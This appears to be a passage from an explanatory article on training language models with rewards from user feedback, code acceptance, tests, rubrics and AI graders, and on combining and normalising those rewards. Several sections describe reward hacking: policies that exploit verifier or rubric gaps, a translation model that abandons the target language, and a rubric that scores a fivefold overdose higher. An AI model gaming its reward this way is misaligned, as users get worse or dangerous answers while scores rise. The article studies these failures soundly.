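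Finding the feedback automatically is also hard. The two annotators in that study agreed fairly well, but when GPT-4o-mini labelled whole conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback. A reward model or policy trained on such labels inherits these errors, on top of any mistakes in the users' feedback itself.

Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts before positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random prompts. They read examples and saw some users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further. Rewarding every answer that users praise would therefore reward some of the worst answers in the log, as well as the flattery that the GPT-4o update became known for.

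### Learning from complaints

A complaint can be useful because it points to a failure and often explains it. To test this, Liu and colleagues collected answers that users had complained about and asked GPT-4o-mini to write better ones. They gave it only the original request in one version, and added the old answer and the complaint in the other. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate 20,000 of the new answers.

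They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-turn questions, and on 500 longer and more detailed requests from WildBench. These are the scores after training on WildChat data:

| New answers written for | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints, without showing the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
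| The same requests, showing the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint raised both models' scores on the short questions of MT-Bench but lowered them on the detailed questions of WildBench, and Mistral's score there fell severely. With data from LMSYS, a collection in which people mostly try out and compare models, the complaints again lowered both models' WildBench scores, and on MT-Bench they helped only Vicuna.

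Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which does harm when a request already states everything the user wants. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) includes an example of how this could happen. A user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. If the vegan recipe becomes the model answer to the original request, the policy learns to give a vegan recipe to everyone who asks for pasta. In that study, a language model classified only 48% of real complaints as ones that should apply to all future users who make the same request.

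Users' general tastes also conflict. Jin and colleagues estimated from the chat histories of 5,000 WildChat users that 50% prefer full answers and 36% prefer short ones. A request to "keep it brief" is therefore good evidence of what that user wants, but not of what other users want.

### Whether the tests undervalue complaints

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that complaints are more useful than such results suggest, and that the tests are at fault. They took 500 hard prompts with good answers and had a model plant errors in the answers, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial condition from a database command. This gave 2,000 flawed answers with known faults. Two models then revised the answers with different amounts of feedback, and a stronger model checked whether the planted error was gone:

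| Feedback the model received | Gemini 3 Flash fixed | Qwen3-8B fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The middle two rows cover a smaller set of prompts, and the paper's text gives lower figures for Qwen3-8B, 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with full feedback. The row "that the answer is wrong" is roughly equivalent to a thumbs-down. Explaining how to fix the error helped the weaker model about three times as much as saying only that the answer was wrong.

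On 1,000 complaints from real conversations, seeing the complaint raised the share of fixed answers from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. This comparison favours feedback, because an answer counted as fixed if it dealt with the complaint, and only one of the two revisions had access to it. The checking model also agreed poorly with a human on these cases, with a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

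In some cases, only the revision made with feedback fixed the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions in these cases without seeing the complaint. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of planted errors, it preferred the fixed answer only 55% of the time, and otherwise it chose the faulty answer or called a tie. On real complaints, it preferred the fixed answer 34% of the time. Revisions made without feedback tended to change style more and content less, and the judging model seems to have favoured the stylistic changes.

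If so, a benchmark judged by a language model can miss the very improvements users asked for. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge their benchmarks, so some of the losses they measured may not be real. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, and a judge's bias toward polished answers wouldn't justify suggesting vegan pasta to every user.

Their title also overstates their results. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86% of the planted errors without any feedback. When the judging model compared an original answer with its corrupted copy, which differed in little else, it picked the original at least 96% of the time. Models can detect most of these errors but miss them when two long answers differ in many ways at once. So did the human annotators, who found the same comparisons too difficult to do reliably.

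### Training on real conversations with a filter

Jin and colleagues got better results from WildChat by turning each complaint into a comparison. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite the criticised answer using the user's follow-up, and marked the rewrite as better than the original. They also gave the model a short profile of each user, drawn from their past conversations, so that it could learn that one user wants numbers without learning that everyone does. Then they trained it on the pairs with direct preference optimization.

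As a test, OpenAI's o3 compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones by estimating how the particular user would rate them. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training, 46.3% after training on rewrites made without users' feedback, and 52.0% after training on rewrites made with it. The feedback therefore contributed about 6 of the 20 points gained. On two standard benchmarks that don't take the user into account, it added only 0.5 and 1.2 points.

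Most of the gain depended on discarding bad pairs. The researchers used an existing reward model to drop rewrites that scored lower than the original, and removed low-quality examples. The method gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with this filtering, but only 2.5 points without it. Users' replies worked well here when they were filtered using a second source of judgment, so the result supports combining sources more than it supports learning from users alone.

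Two features of the design limit what the result shows. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones written by Llama, so a user's complaint about the original answer may not fit the new one. The paper's gain on reasoning tests, from 26.5% to 31.8%, came from simulated users who pointed to the faulty step in a maths solution, whereas real users would first have to find that step.

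### Mouse movement and gaze

Most users neither click nor complain, but nearly all of them move a mouse. Chang and colleagues recruited paid online workers to ask chatbots about topics of their choice while a website recorded their mouse movements and, through the webcam, roughly where they were looking. The final dataset has 1,336 tasks from 59 workers. In about half of the tasks, the workers saw two answers side by side and marked which they preferred, and the researchers tried to predict that choice. They then used the predictions to train eight small language models and measured how much GPT-4.1-mini's score for the answers rose, on a scale from 1 to 10:

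| What the reward model used | Correct predictions | Gain after training |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Behaviour, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Behaviour, without mouse movement | 61% | 0.11 |
| Behaviour, with both | 64% | 0.19 |

Predictions from the text of the answers were barely better than guessing, which would be right about half of the time. All four chatbots wrote competent answers, and the workers didn't know the topics well. Behaviour helped because people tend to spend longer on an answer they like and read more of it. Mouse activity was most informative for long answers, which people have to scroll to read.

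Different models achieved the two results in the paper's abstract, the rise in accuracy from 55% to 64% and the near tripling of the gain from training, though the abstract reads as if one model had achieved both. The most accurate model gained 0.19, and the near tripling came from a less accurate model without gaze data. This is another case of the mismatch that Metz and colleagues saw between a reward model's accuracy and the policy it produces.

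Even the 64% is probably too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features by looking at all the data, including the cases they later tested on. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%, which is still better than with the text alone. But the data came from paid workers who had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation. The reward model also needed the workers' explicit choices to learn what their movements meant, and it can't score a new answer until somebody has read that answer.

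### Accepted and rejected code

Code completion is a much better setting for learning from behaviour. The editor shows a suggestion in grey, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. A programmer who wants the suggestion has a strong reason to press Tab, so the propensity to respond is high and not pressing it suggests rejection.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how the company behind the Cursor editor trains on this signal. Its Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day and has to decide both what to suggest and whether to suggest anything. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

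0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. Showing nothing earns 0, so the policy learns to show nothing when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. This reward of 0 works like the outside option in Rho and Lee's method. The user's keypress supplies the reward directly, so there is no separate reward model.

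The training method needs *on-policy data*, meaning users' reactions to suggestions from the current version of the model. Cursor therefore releases new versions to users throughout the day. According to Jain, releasing a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of programming, but rejected fewer. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, users rejected 700 of every 1,000 old suggestions, while the new model would make 790 suggestions and users would reject about 487. Fewer unwanted suggestions help anyone trying to concentrate, but these are the company's own figures, and they measure much the same thing that the model was rewarded for.

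Even for coding assistants, designers have to decide how long to wait before treating no response as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar set-up for an open-source coding assistant, which records a rejection if the user makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who spends 12 seconds checking a long suggestion before accepting it would count as having rejected it. Training on this feedback would push the policy towards suggestions that people can judge quickly.

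Acceptance can also mislead in the other direction, because people accept code and then delete it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports 20% more "accepted and retained characters" for a new Copilot model, alongside a 12% higher acceptance rate. Counting the characters that users keep is harder to game than counting acceptances. Such measures can also be used to check a finished model. GitHub tests each new candidate offline, with its own staff, and in A/B experiments, which randomly assign users to versions.

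### Consent and privacy

People who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down know that they are giving an opinion, even if they don't know where it goes, but they usually don't realize that copying a paragraph or resting the mouse on a sentence can also count as feedback. Developers therefore have the least reason to assume consent for the signals that are easiest to collect.

Researchers obtained consent in different ways. WildChat offered free access to GPT models in exchange for the logs. Chang and colleagues had approval from an ethics board, asked workers for consent before they began, stored no video and removed the workers' IDs before publication. They warn that their results could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without asking. Jain's account of Cursor Tab doesn't discuss consent, which the company covers on separate privacy and data-use pages.

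The context needed to interpret a user's reaction is usually more sensitive than the reaction itself. A keypress is useful for training only with the suggestion and the code around it, and that code may belong to the programmer's employer. A complaint makes sense only with the conversation before it. Liu and colleagues warn that training on dialogues could leak private information, and they ask that others use their method only for research. The user profiles that Jin and colleagues wrote are more sensitive still, because they combine what a person revealed across many conversations into one description.

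Consent also affects whose feedback a developer gets. People who trade their logs for free access, or who agree to a webcam, aren't a random sample of users, and correcting for propensity among them doesn't account for the people who declined. But one finding suggests that developers could manage with less data from each person. With the total amount of data held equal, Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users with a few interactions each than from 10 users with many.

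## Automatic tests and written criteria beside human judgments

Automatic graders can score every answer a policy writes without involving users, which avoids the problems of missing feedback and consent. A developer can have a program check an answer, or have a language model grade it against written criteria or pick the better of two answers. People still decide what earns a reward, but they make most of those decisions before training starts.

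### Verifiable rewards

A *verifiable reward* is a score that a program computes, for example by running a unit test or checking a final answer. The policy check in the refund example was one. For maths problems, the score often has two parts, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. One part rewards the policy for putting its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that the program can find it. The other rewards an answer that matches the known solution.

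Automatic checking still depends on human judgment about the problem, the solution and what counts as a match. If the solution is 1/2, a strict rule may reject 0.5. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese developer StepFun, compares two ways of checking answers to science and maths problems. After 450 training steps, checking with a language model gave results 2.0% better on average than checking with a standard rule-based program.

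A check of the final answer can also be too lenient. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading with written criteria, describes work on penalising such faulty steps. It also cites a study in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with written criteria for open questions worked better than using either alone.

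For code, the usual check is to run tests. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from Zhipu AI, describes over 10,000 practice tasks that the model's developers built from real bug reports and programmers' fixes. Some tests must fail before the repair and pass afterwards, while others must pass both times, to catch repairs that break something else. The tests therefore already reflect the programmers' judgment of what their software should do. The machines that run the tests sometimes crash, and the developers discard the affected attempts because a crash is not evidence about the policy's code.

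Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. *Formal verification* is stricter because it tries to prove that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a policy to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 before training to 0.539 for the final version. That version earned 0.752 on the training tasks, however, and an earlier version had done better on the held-out ones.

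According to the paper, a rising reward shows only that the policy is getting better at passing the verifier's checks, and it may not be getting better at the original tasks. For example, if the specification for a sorting program says only that the output must be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The proof that it does is valid, but the specification omits the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input.

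### Rubrics

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria against which a person or model grades an output. Rubrics suit tasks with no single correct answer, provided someone can say what a good answer needs. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested them on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions:

1. A strong language model reads a question and a reference answer, and writes a rubric for that question. The rubrics have 7.5 items on average, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
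2. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, writes 16 answers to the question.
3. GPT-4o-mini grades each answer. In one version it marks each item as met or not met, and a program combines the marks. In the other it reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10.
4. Training makes the answers that scored above the average of the 16 more likely, and the others less likely.

When a program combines the marks, the formula is

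reward = total weight of the items met / total weight of all the items

One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is far too acidic. In the reference answer, the total is 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit for amounts of dissolved salts), but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

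Now take two invented answers. Answer X calculates the 780 mEq correctly and recommends giving all of it within four hours. Answer Y recommends 150 mEq for this patient but doesn't show any calculation. Here are their grades on four items adapted from the question's rubric, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to essential and important items:

| Rubric item | Weight | Answer X | Answer Y |
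|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours (essential) | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Uses the right formula for the total (essential) | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Shows the working (important) | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Takes account of the patient's weight and blood values (important) | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **2.4 / 3.4 = 71%** | **1.7 / 3.4 = 50%** |

X recommends more than five times the right dose and still gets the higher reward, so training would push the policy towards answers like X. The 71% alone doesn't show that the missing part was the dose. Y would win only if the first item had a weight above 1.7, and this threshold would be higher in a rubric with more minor items. A rule that no other item can make up for a dangerous dose would be safer.

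Benchmarks can hide the same failure. The paper's main medical test, HealthBench, also adds up points from rubrics. Removing the importance labels from the training rubrics raised the policy's HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%. The labels therefore don't seem to matter for the average, but the average wouldn't show whether dangerous doses had become more common.

### How much the rubrics helped

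To compare ways of grading, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Score from 1 to 10, without a reference answer | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
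| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Switching from a plain score to a rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. A reference answer added 7.8 points to plain scoring and 3.9 to rubrics. In this experiment, a rubric helped about as much as a reference answer, and their benefits partly overlapped, presumably because both show the grader what the answer should contain. The paper says that even its weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" plain scoring with a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points.

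Model-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones, which could save the expense of paying doctors to write thousands of them. But they did this well only when the models were given reference answers, which experts had written for some of the questions.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the test answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes in training could have done so again in the test. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is a more independent check because each question has a known answer. The relative improvement from using rubrics instead of plain scoring without a reference answer was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond and up to 31% on HealthBench. The difference in subject may explain some of that gap.

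People can contribute to a rubric system by choosing the criteria, setting the weights and checking the grader. The criteria seem to be the hardest part to automate. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question. The score was 37.2% with or without the model-written pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that predicting a model's most common or most serious mistakes often takes human intuition and expertise.

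### AI feedback

*AI feedback* means judgments that a language model makes in place of a person. The model may grade an answer with a rubric or, in the older form, compare two answers. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI used a model to compare answers according to written principles to make an assistant less harmful, while people still compared answers for helpfulness. Google researchers popularised the name RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) in 2023, when they found that a model's comparisons could work about as well as people's for summaries and dialogue.

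People still write the grader's instructions and should check its judgments against human ones. *GLM-5* reports that scores on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, depended on which model graded the answers and on the wording of its instructions. Some open models were systematically biased as graders. The developers chose OpenAI's o3-mini because it agreed best with human-annotated answers. They used it for testing, but a biased grader would do more harm in training, where the policy can learn to exploit the bias.

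*Step 3.5 Flash* describes two corrections to graders used in training. A grader may pick the right answer for a bad reason, so the developers used a second model to check the grader's reasoning and lower its reward when the logic was flawed. This improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark over 200 training steps. For research reports, another grader marked each rubric item as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The middle mark often didn't match experts' preferences, so the developers converted the three marks into two.

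AI feedback is cheap, but it can share people's biases towards particular formats, as *From Lists to Emojis* found for GPT-4. A language model that compares two answers to a legal question may also have no more legal knowledge than the policy that generated them.

### Nemotron-Cascade

A developer with several imperfect graders can use each only where it is reliable. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, describe how Nvidia trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters this way. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, they went through five stages of reinforcement learning in this order:

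1. **General chat.** A reward model trained on preference comparisons scores the answers.
2. **Instruction following.** A program checks whether answers obey precise instructions, such as a word limit.
3. **Maths.** Rules compare the final answer with the known one.
4. **Competitive programming.** A program runs the code on tests.
5. **Software repair.** The policy fixes faults in real software projects.

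The order also saves time. Checking a maths answer is orders of magnitude faster than running code, so training in a separate maths stage doesn't have to wait for slow programming tests.

The reward model had 72 billion parameters and learned from 82,000 preference pairs. About 46,000 came from two public datasets of annotated answers. For the rest, the researchers had a stronger model answer a slightly off-topic version of the prompt and paired its answer with a better one from a weaker model. They explain that without these worse answers from the stronger model, the reward model would have found it too easy to tell the two answers in a pair apart.

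The reward model's training data covered science and code, but the researchers removed maths and competitive-programming prompts from the chat stage, where the reward model would have graded the policy's answers. They considered its scores on these prompts less reliable than applying rules or running the code. In early experiments, leaving the maths prompts in had lowered the result on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, by 2%. If that means percentage points, the policy got about 0.6 more problems wrong. The effect is small and the paper gives no measure of chance variation for it, so it's modest evidence for keeping such prompts away from the reward model.

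The finished reward model scored 98.4% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer. This doesn't guarantee that it judges maths well during training, because a reward model can score well on such a test and still misjudge the new answers of a policy trained against it. The early experiments may also have used a weaker reward model. The researchers found that the reward model with the highest RewardBench score didn't necessarily produce the best policy, much as Metz and colleagues found in their robot simulations.

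The chat stage improved results on maths and code, although it contained no maths or code prompts, apparently because the reward model discouraged long and repetitive answers. But it lowered results on IFEval, a test of precise instructions that a program can check. Wang, Lee and colleagues explain that the qualities people prefer can conflict with strict instructions. For example, an annotator may well prefer a full answer to one that stops at the requested 100 words.

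Later stages more than made up for the loss. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 70.8% on IFEval before reinforcement learning and 90.2% at the end. Its AIME25 score rose from 72.8% to 80.1%. These gains come from the whole sequence of stages, so they don't show how much keeping the graders separate helped.

### How newer models divide the work

Two reports from 2026 describe a similar division but handle tasks without a checkable answer differently. For these tasks, *Step 3.5 Flash* uses a *generative reward model*, a language model that reasons about an answer before judging it. The model, trained on preference pairs, compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and estimates the chance that the new one wins. The developers give zero reward to any answer with made-up citations or overconfident claims, even if it beats the reference.

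*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the conventional reward model for such tasks with the policy itself, which grades answers using rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's grading along with its writing. The report says this works better and needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but gives no figures for that claim. An obvious risk is that a policy that misunderstands a subject may approve its own mistakes.

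| | Programs and rules | Language models as graders | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Lee and colleagues | Precise instructions, maths, competitive programming | A reward model for software repair that doesn't run the code | Reward model for general chat |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Logic, precise instructions, code | Science and maths answers, search results, research reports | Generative reward model for other tasks without a checkable answer |
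| *DeepSeek-V4* | Tasks that are easy to check | The policy grades other tasks with rubrics | A small set of human annotations |

All three use programs to judge responses where programs can do so. They differ most on general conversation, where Nvidia still used a conventional reward model and DeepSeek has largely replaced human comparisons with rubrics.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes training three specialist models, one for science and maths, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. The training includes human preferences and safety signals. The company's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes a single reward that penalises both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals according to how much harm could result. A program can apply such a scale, but somebody has to decide how bad an unnecessary refusal is compared with a dangerous answer.

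These comparisons depend on what developers choose to publish. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists several recent models whose developers use rubric-like criteria, including criteria for creativity and consistency in GLM-5's role-playing data. It notes that developers often document these practices only partially.

### Whether automatic rewards make human feedback unnecessary

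Automatic tests can provide almost all the feedback for some models. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning uses only verifiable rewards. The developers chose this method because a program could check the answer to every prompt in their training data. A separate reward model would only have added noise. The choice was sensible, but it works because the developers controlled the prompts. Users of a general assistant also ask for advice, jokes and letters of condolence, which a program can't check in the same way.

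A rubric for a condolence letter could require that it name the person who died, mention something they did and avoid clichés. A letter could meet all of these criteria and still sound impersonal. Someone in mourning would notice this at once and could pick the better of two letters, even if they couldn't have written the missing criterion beforehand.

Defenders of automatic rewards could reply that graders don't have to be perfect. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) claims in its subtitle that post-training is "robust to erroneous rewards". If so, developers can worry less about a grader that sometimes misreads an answer. But a perfectly accurate grader would still have given Answer X 71%, because, as the paper also points out, being able to verify an outcome doesn't settle what to reward or by how much.

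*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers more direct evidence that better graders aren't enough. A policy can raise its score by fooling the grader, or by meeting the written criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric leaves out. A stronger grader should fix the first problem but not the second. Even when a stronger grader was used in training, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. Judges without a rubric have biases too, so this doesn't prove that the answers got worse, but it is what we would expect if the policy had learned to satisfy the rubric at the expense of qualities it leaves out.

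Human comparisons can help write better criteria. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), for example, learns its rubrics from people's preferences. Comparisons can also expose a bad rubric. A developer could regularly show people answers from before and after training, without showing them the rubric, and ask which they prefer. If the rubric score keeps rising while people start to choose the old answers, more training on the same rubric will probably make the answers worse.

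## Combining rewards that differ in scale and aim

A developer who has preference scores, rubric marks and test results for the same policy has to decide what to do when they disagree. There are several methods, each with different drawbacks. The developer can convert all the feedback to one format and train a single reward model on it, or use different kinds of feedback in successive stages of training. It is also possible to take a weighted sum of the rewards, make one reward a condition for another, or give each reward its own set of prompts.

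### Converting everything to comparisons

Aponte, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Fine-Tuning LLMs Using Heterogeneous Feedback*, convert every dataset to the simplest format among them, such as comparisons. They rank answers by their numerical scores, then pair the best with the worst. They avoid converting comparisons to scores because a comparison doesn't contain enough information to produce a reliable score.

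They combined two datasets. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out which of two things a sentence refers to. OpenAssistant contains conversations with several numerical scores for each answer, and one of its prompts asks which affordable graphics card to buy for training a language model. The conversion works like this:

1. Someone chooses one of the scores. Aponte and colleagues chose toxicity because they wanted to reduce bias.
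2. The program discards every prompt that has only one answer.
3. For each remaining prompt, it keeps the most toxic and the least toxic answer and drops the rest.
4. It marks the less toxic answer as the winner.

In the paper's example, the winning answer about graphics cards begins "It is difficult to say" and the losing one begins "It heavily depends on the size". The losing answer's toxicity score is 0.0004, so neither answer is toxic in any ordinary sense. But the pair looks the same as one where an annotator preferred a polite answer to an abusive one, and it doesn't show which answer gives better advice. Dropping pairs with small score differences would help, and the framework has a filter for this.

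The method can still be useful. On Aponte and colleagues' main measure of gender bias, where 0 means no bias, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 0.46 before training, 0.92 after RLHF on WinoGrande alone, and 0.36 after RLHF on both datasets. The model trained on both also began to follow simple instructions, which the models trained only on WinoGrande rarely did. These gains came from adding a second dataset with different content, so they don't show that a second *type* of feedback helped. The filter's effect was unclear, because keeping 60% of the data gave the best accuracy but keeping all of it gave the lowest score on the main bias measure.

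MAVRL avoids these losses by keeping a separate formula for each type of feedback.

### Training in stages

Feedback used in successive training stages doesn't need a common format. A model can first imitate demonstrations and then learn from comparisons, as InstructGPT did, without anyone having to assign reward scores to the demonstrations.

Training in stages, each with its own reward, gives the developer less control over the trade-offs because a later stage can undo earlier work. Nemotron-Cascade's chat stage, for example, undid earlier training on following precise instructions. The last stage has an advantage because no later stage can reverse its effects. Developers can mix prompts from earlier stages into later ones, but then they have to choose the proportions, which act as weights on the rewards.

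### Weighted sums and the problem of scale

The most direct way to combine rewards is to multiply each by a weight and add the results. A reward's influence depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary, so the weights alone don't show how much each reward counts.

Suppose a company gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and user approval a weight of 0.1. Among the answers to a typical prompt, helpfulness scores have a spread (a standard deviation) of 0.5, and approval scores have a spread of 4, because the two reward models happen to use different units. Their contributions to differences in the total are

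helpfulness: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

approval: 0.1 × 4 = 0.40

Approval therefore has more influence than helpfulness, with a seventh of the weight. The usual remedy is to *normalise* each reward first, by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread. Take two answers to a prompt for which the average scores are 1.75 for helpfulness and 3 for approval:

| | Helpfulness | Approval | Weighted sum | Weighted sum after normalising |
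|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer P, which corrects the user's mistake | 2.0 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| Answer Q, which is pleasant but less useful | 1.5 | 5 | 1.55 | −0.30 |

Q wins with the raw scores, and P wins clearly once both rewards are on the same scale.

Many developers train with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which normalises rewards too late to solve this problem. The policy generates a group of answers to one prompt, and the program adds up the rewards for each answer. It then subtracts the group's average total from each answer's total and divides the difference by the spread of the totals. The result is the answer's *advantage*, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Because the program adds the rewards before normalising, Q still gets the higher advantage.

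Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, if the rewards are unrelated and the group is large, the correlation between a reward and the advantage, which shows how strongly that reward influences training, equals the reward's contribution divided by the spread of the total. In the example, the total has a spread of √(0.35² + 0.40²), or about 0.53, so the correlations are 0.66 for helpfulness and 0.75 for approval. With normalised rewards and the same weights, they would be 0.99 and 0.14.

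The researchers also trained models to translate from English with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. Trained on the plain sum of the two, a small Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. When the target language was Chinese, 69% of its outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 15% before training. Normalising each reward reduced this to 6%.

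GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, preferred the Chinese translations from normalised training to the original model's 72% of the time, but preferred those from training on the plain sum of rewards only 33% of the time. Adding a heavy penalty for output in the wrong language nearly closed the gap, raising the rates to 74% and 71.5%. Most of the damage in this case came from omitting an obvious check on the output language.

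Rewards can also differ in scale when no human judgments are involved. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes training with two automatic rewards: a voting score between 0 and 1, and a certainty score whose size depends on the model's vocabulary. When the researchers added the two before normalising, the certainty score influenced the updates roughly ten times as much as the voting score.

Adding rewards before normalising them also discards information. Suppose a policy writes two answers and a program runs two pass/fail tests on each. If one answer passes both tests and the other passes neither, GRPO gives them advantages of 0.71 and −0.71. It gives the same advantages if the better answer passes only one test. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each test separately, which gives ±1.41 in the first case and ±0.71 in the second. Over five training runs on a task that involves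 calling software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) changes only the number that GRPO divides by, replacing it with one based on the correlations between the rewards. In the paper's example with three rewards, one reward's variance makes up 91% of the variance of the total, so under GRPO its scale largely determines the size of the update for that prompt. CorrGRPO doesn't change the sum of the rewards, so Q would still beat P.

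The method nevertheless did well on programming problems. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 24.1% of 228 test problems, compared with 15.8% with GRPO and 16.2% with Liu and colleagues' method. All seven rewards in that experiment ranged from 0 to 1 before weighting, so scale was less of a problem than in the helpfulness example.

### What normalising doesn't fix

After the rewards are normalised, each weight roughly reflects how much its reward counts, but somebody still has to choose the weights. Ichihara and colleagues' method weights all rewards equally, which they acknowledge is a problem when safety matters more than style, or when one reward model is less reliable than another.

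Normalising within each group can also magnify noise. Suppose 16 answers to a harmless question are equally safe, but their safety scores differ by about 0.01 because the reward model is imperfect. Dividing by that spread makes the differences as large as those between safe and dangerous answers to another prompt.

Fixed averages and spreads avoid this. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes measuring them on a large sample of answers before reinforcement learning starts and then freezing them, because they fluctuate a lot while the policy changes quickly. Ichihara and colleagues found that fixed values worked almost as well as normalising within each group. But the values differed between kinds of text, and using the wrong ones made learning unstable.

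Rewards on a common scale can still differ in how easy they are to earn. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Writing less is much easier than solving harder problems. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect.

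### Weighting criteria by reliability

Some methods try to set the weights from the data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a language model grade answers on ten safety rules, such as respecting privacy and avoiding stereotypes. They then measured the *entropy* of each rule's grades, which is 0 if every answer gets the same grade and highest if the grades are evenly spread. Rules with higher entropy were worse at predicting which answers people preferred, with a correlation of −0.96 on one dataset and −0.84 on another. ENCORE therefore gives them less weight:

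weight of a rule = e^(−entropy / 2) / sum of e^(−entropy / 2) over all the rules

Suppose there are only two rules. The first gives 90% of answers the top grade and 10% the bottom one, so its entropy is 0.33. The second spreads its grades evenly over five levels, so its entropy is 1.61. The formula gives the first rule 66% of the weight and the second 34%.

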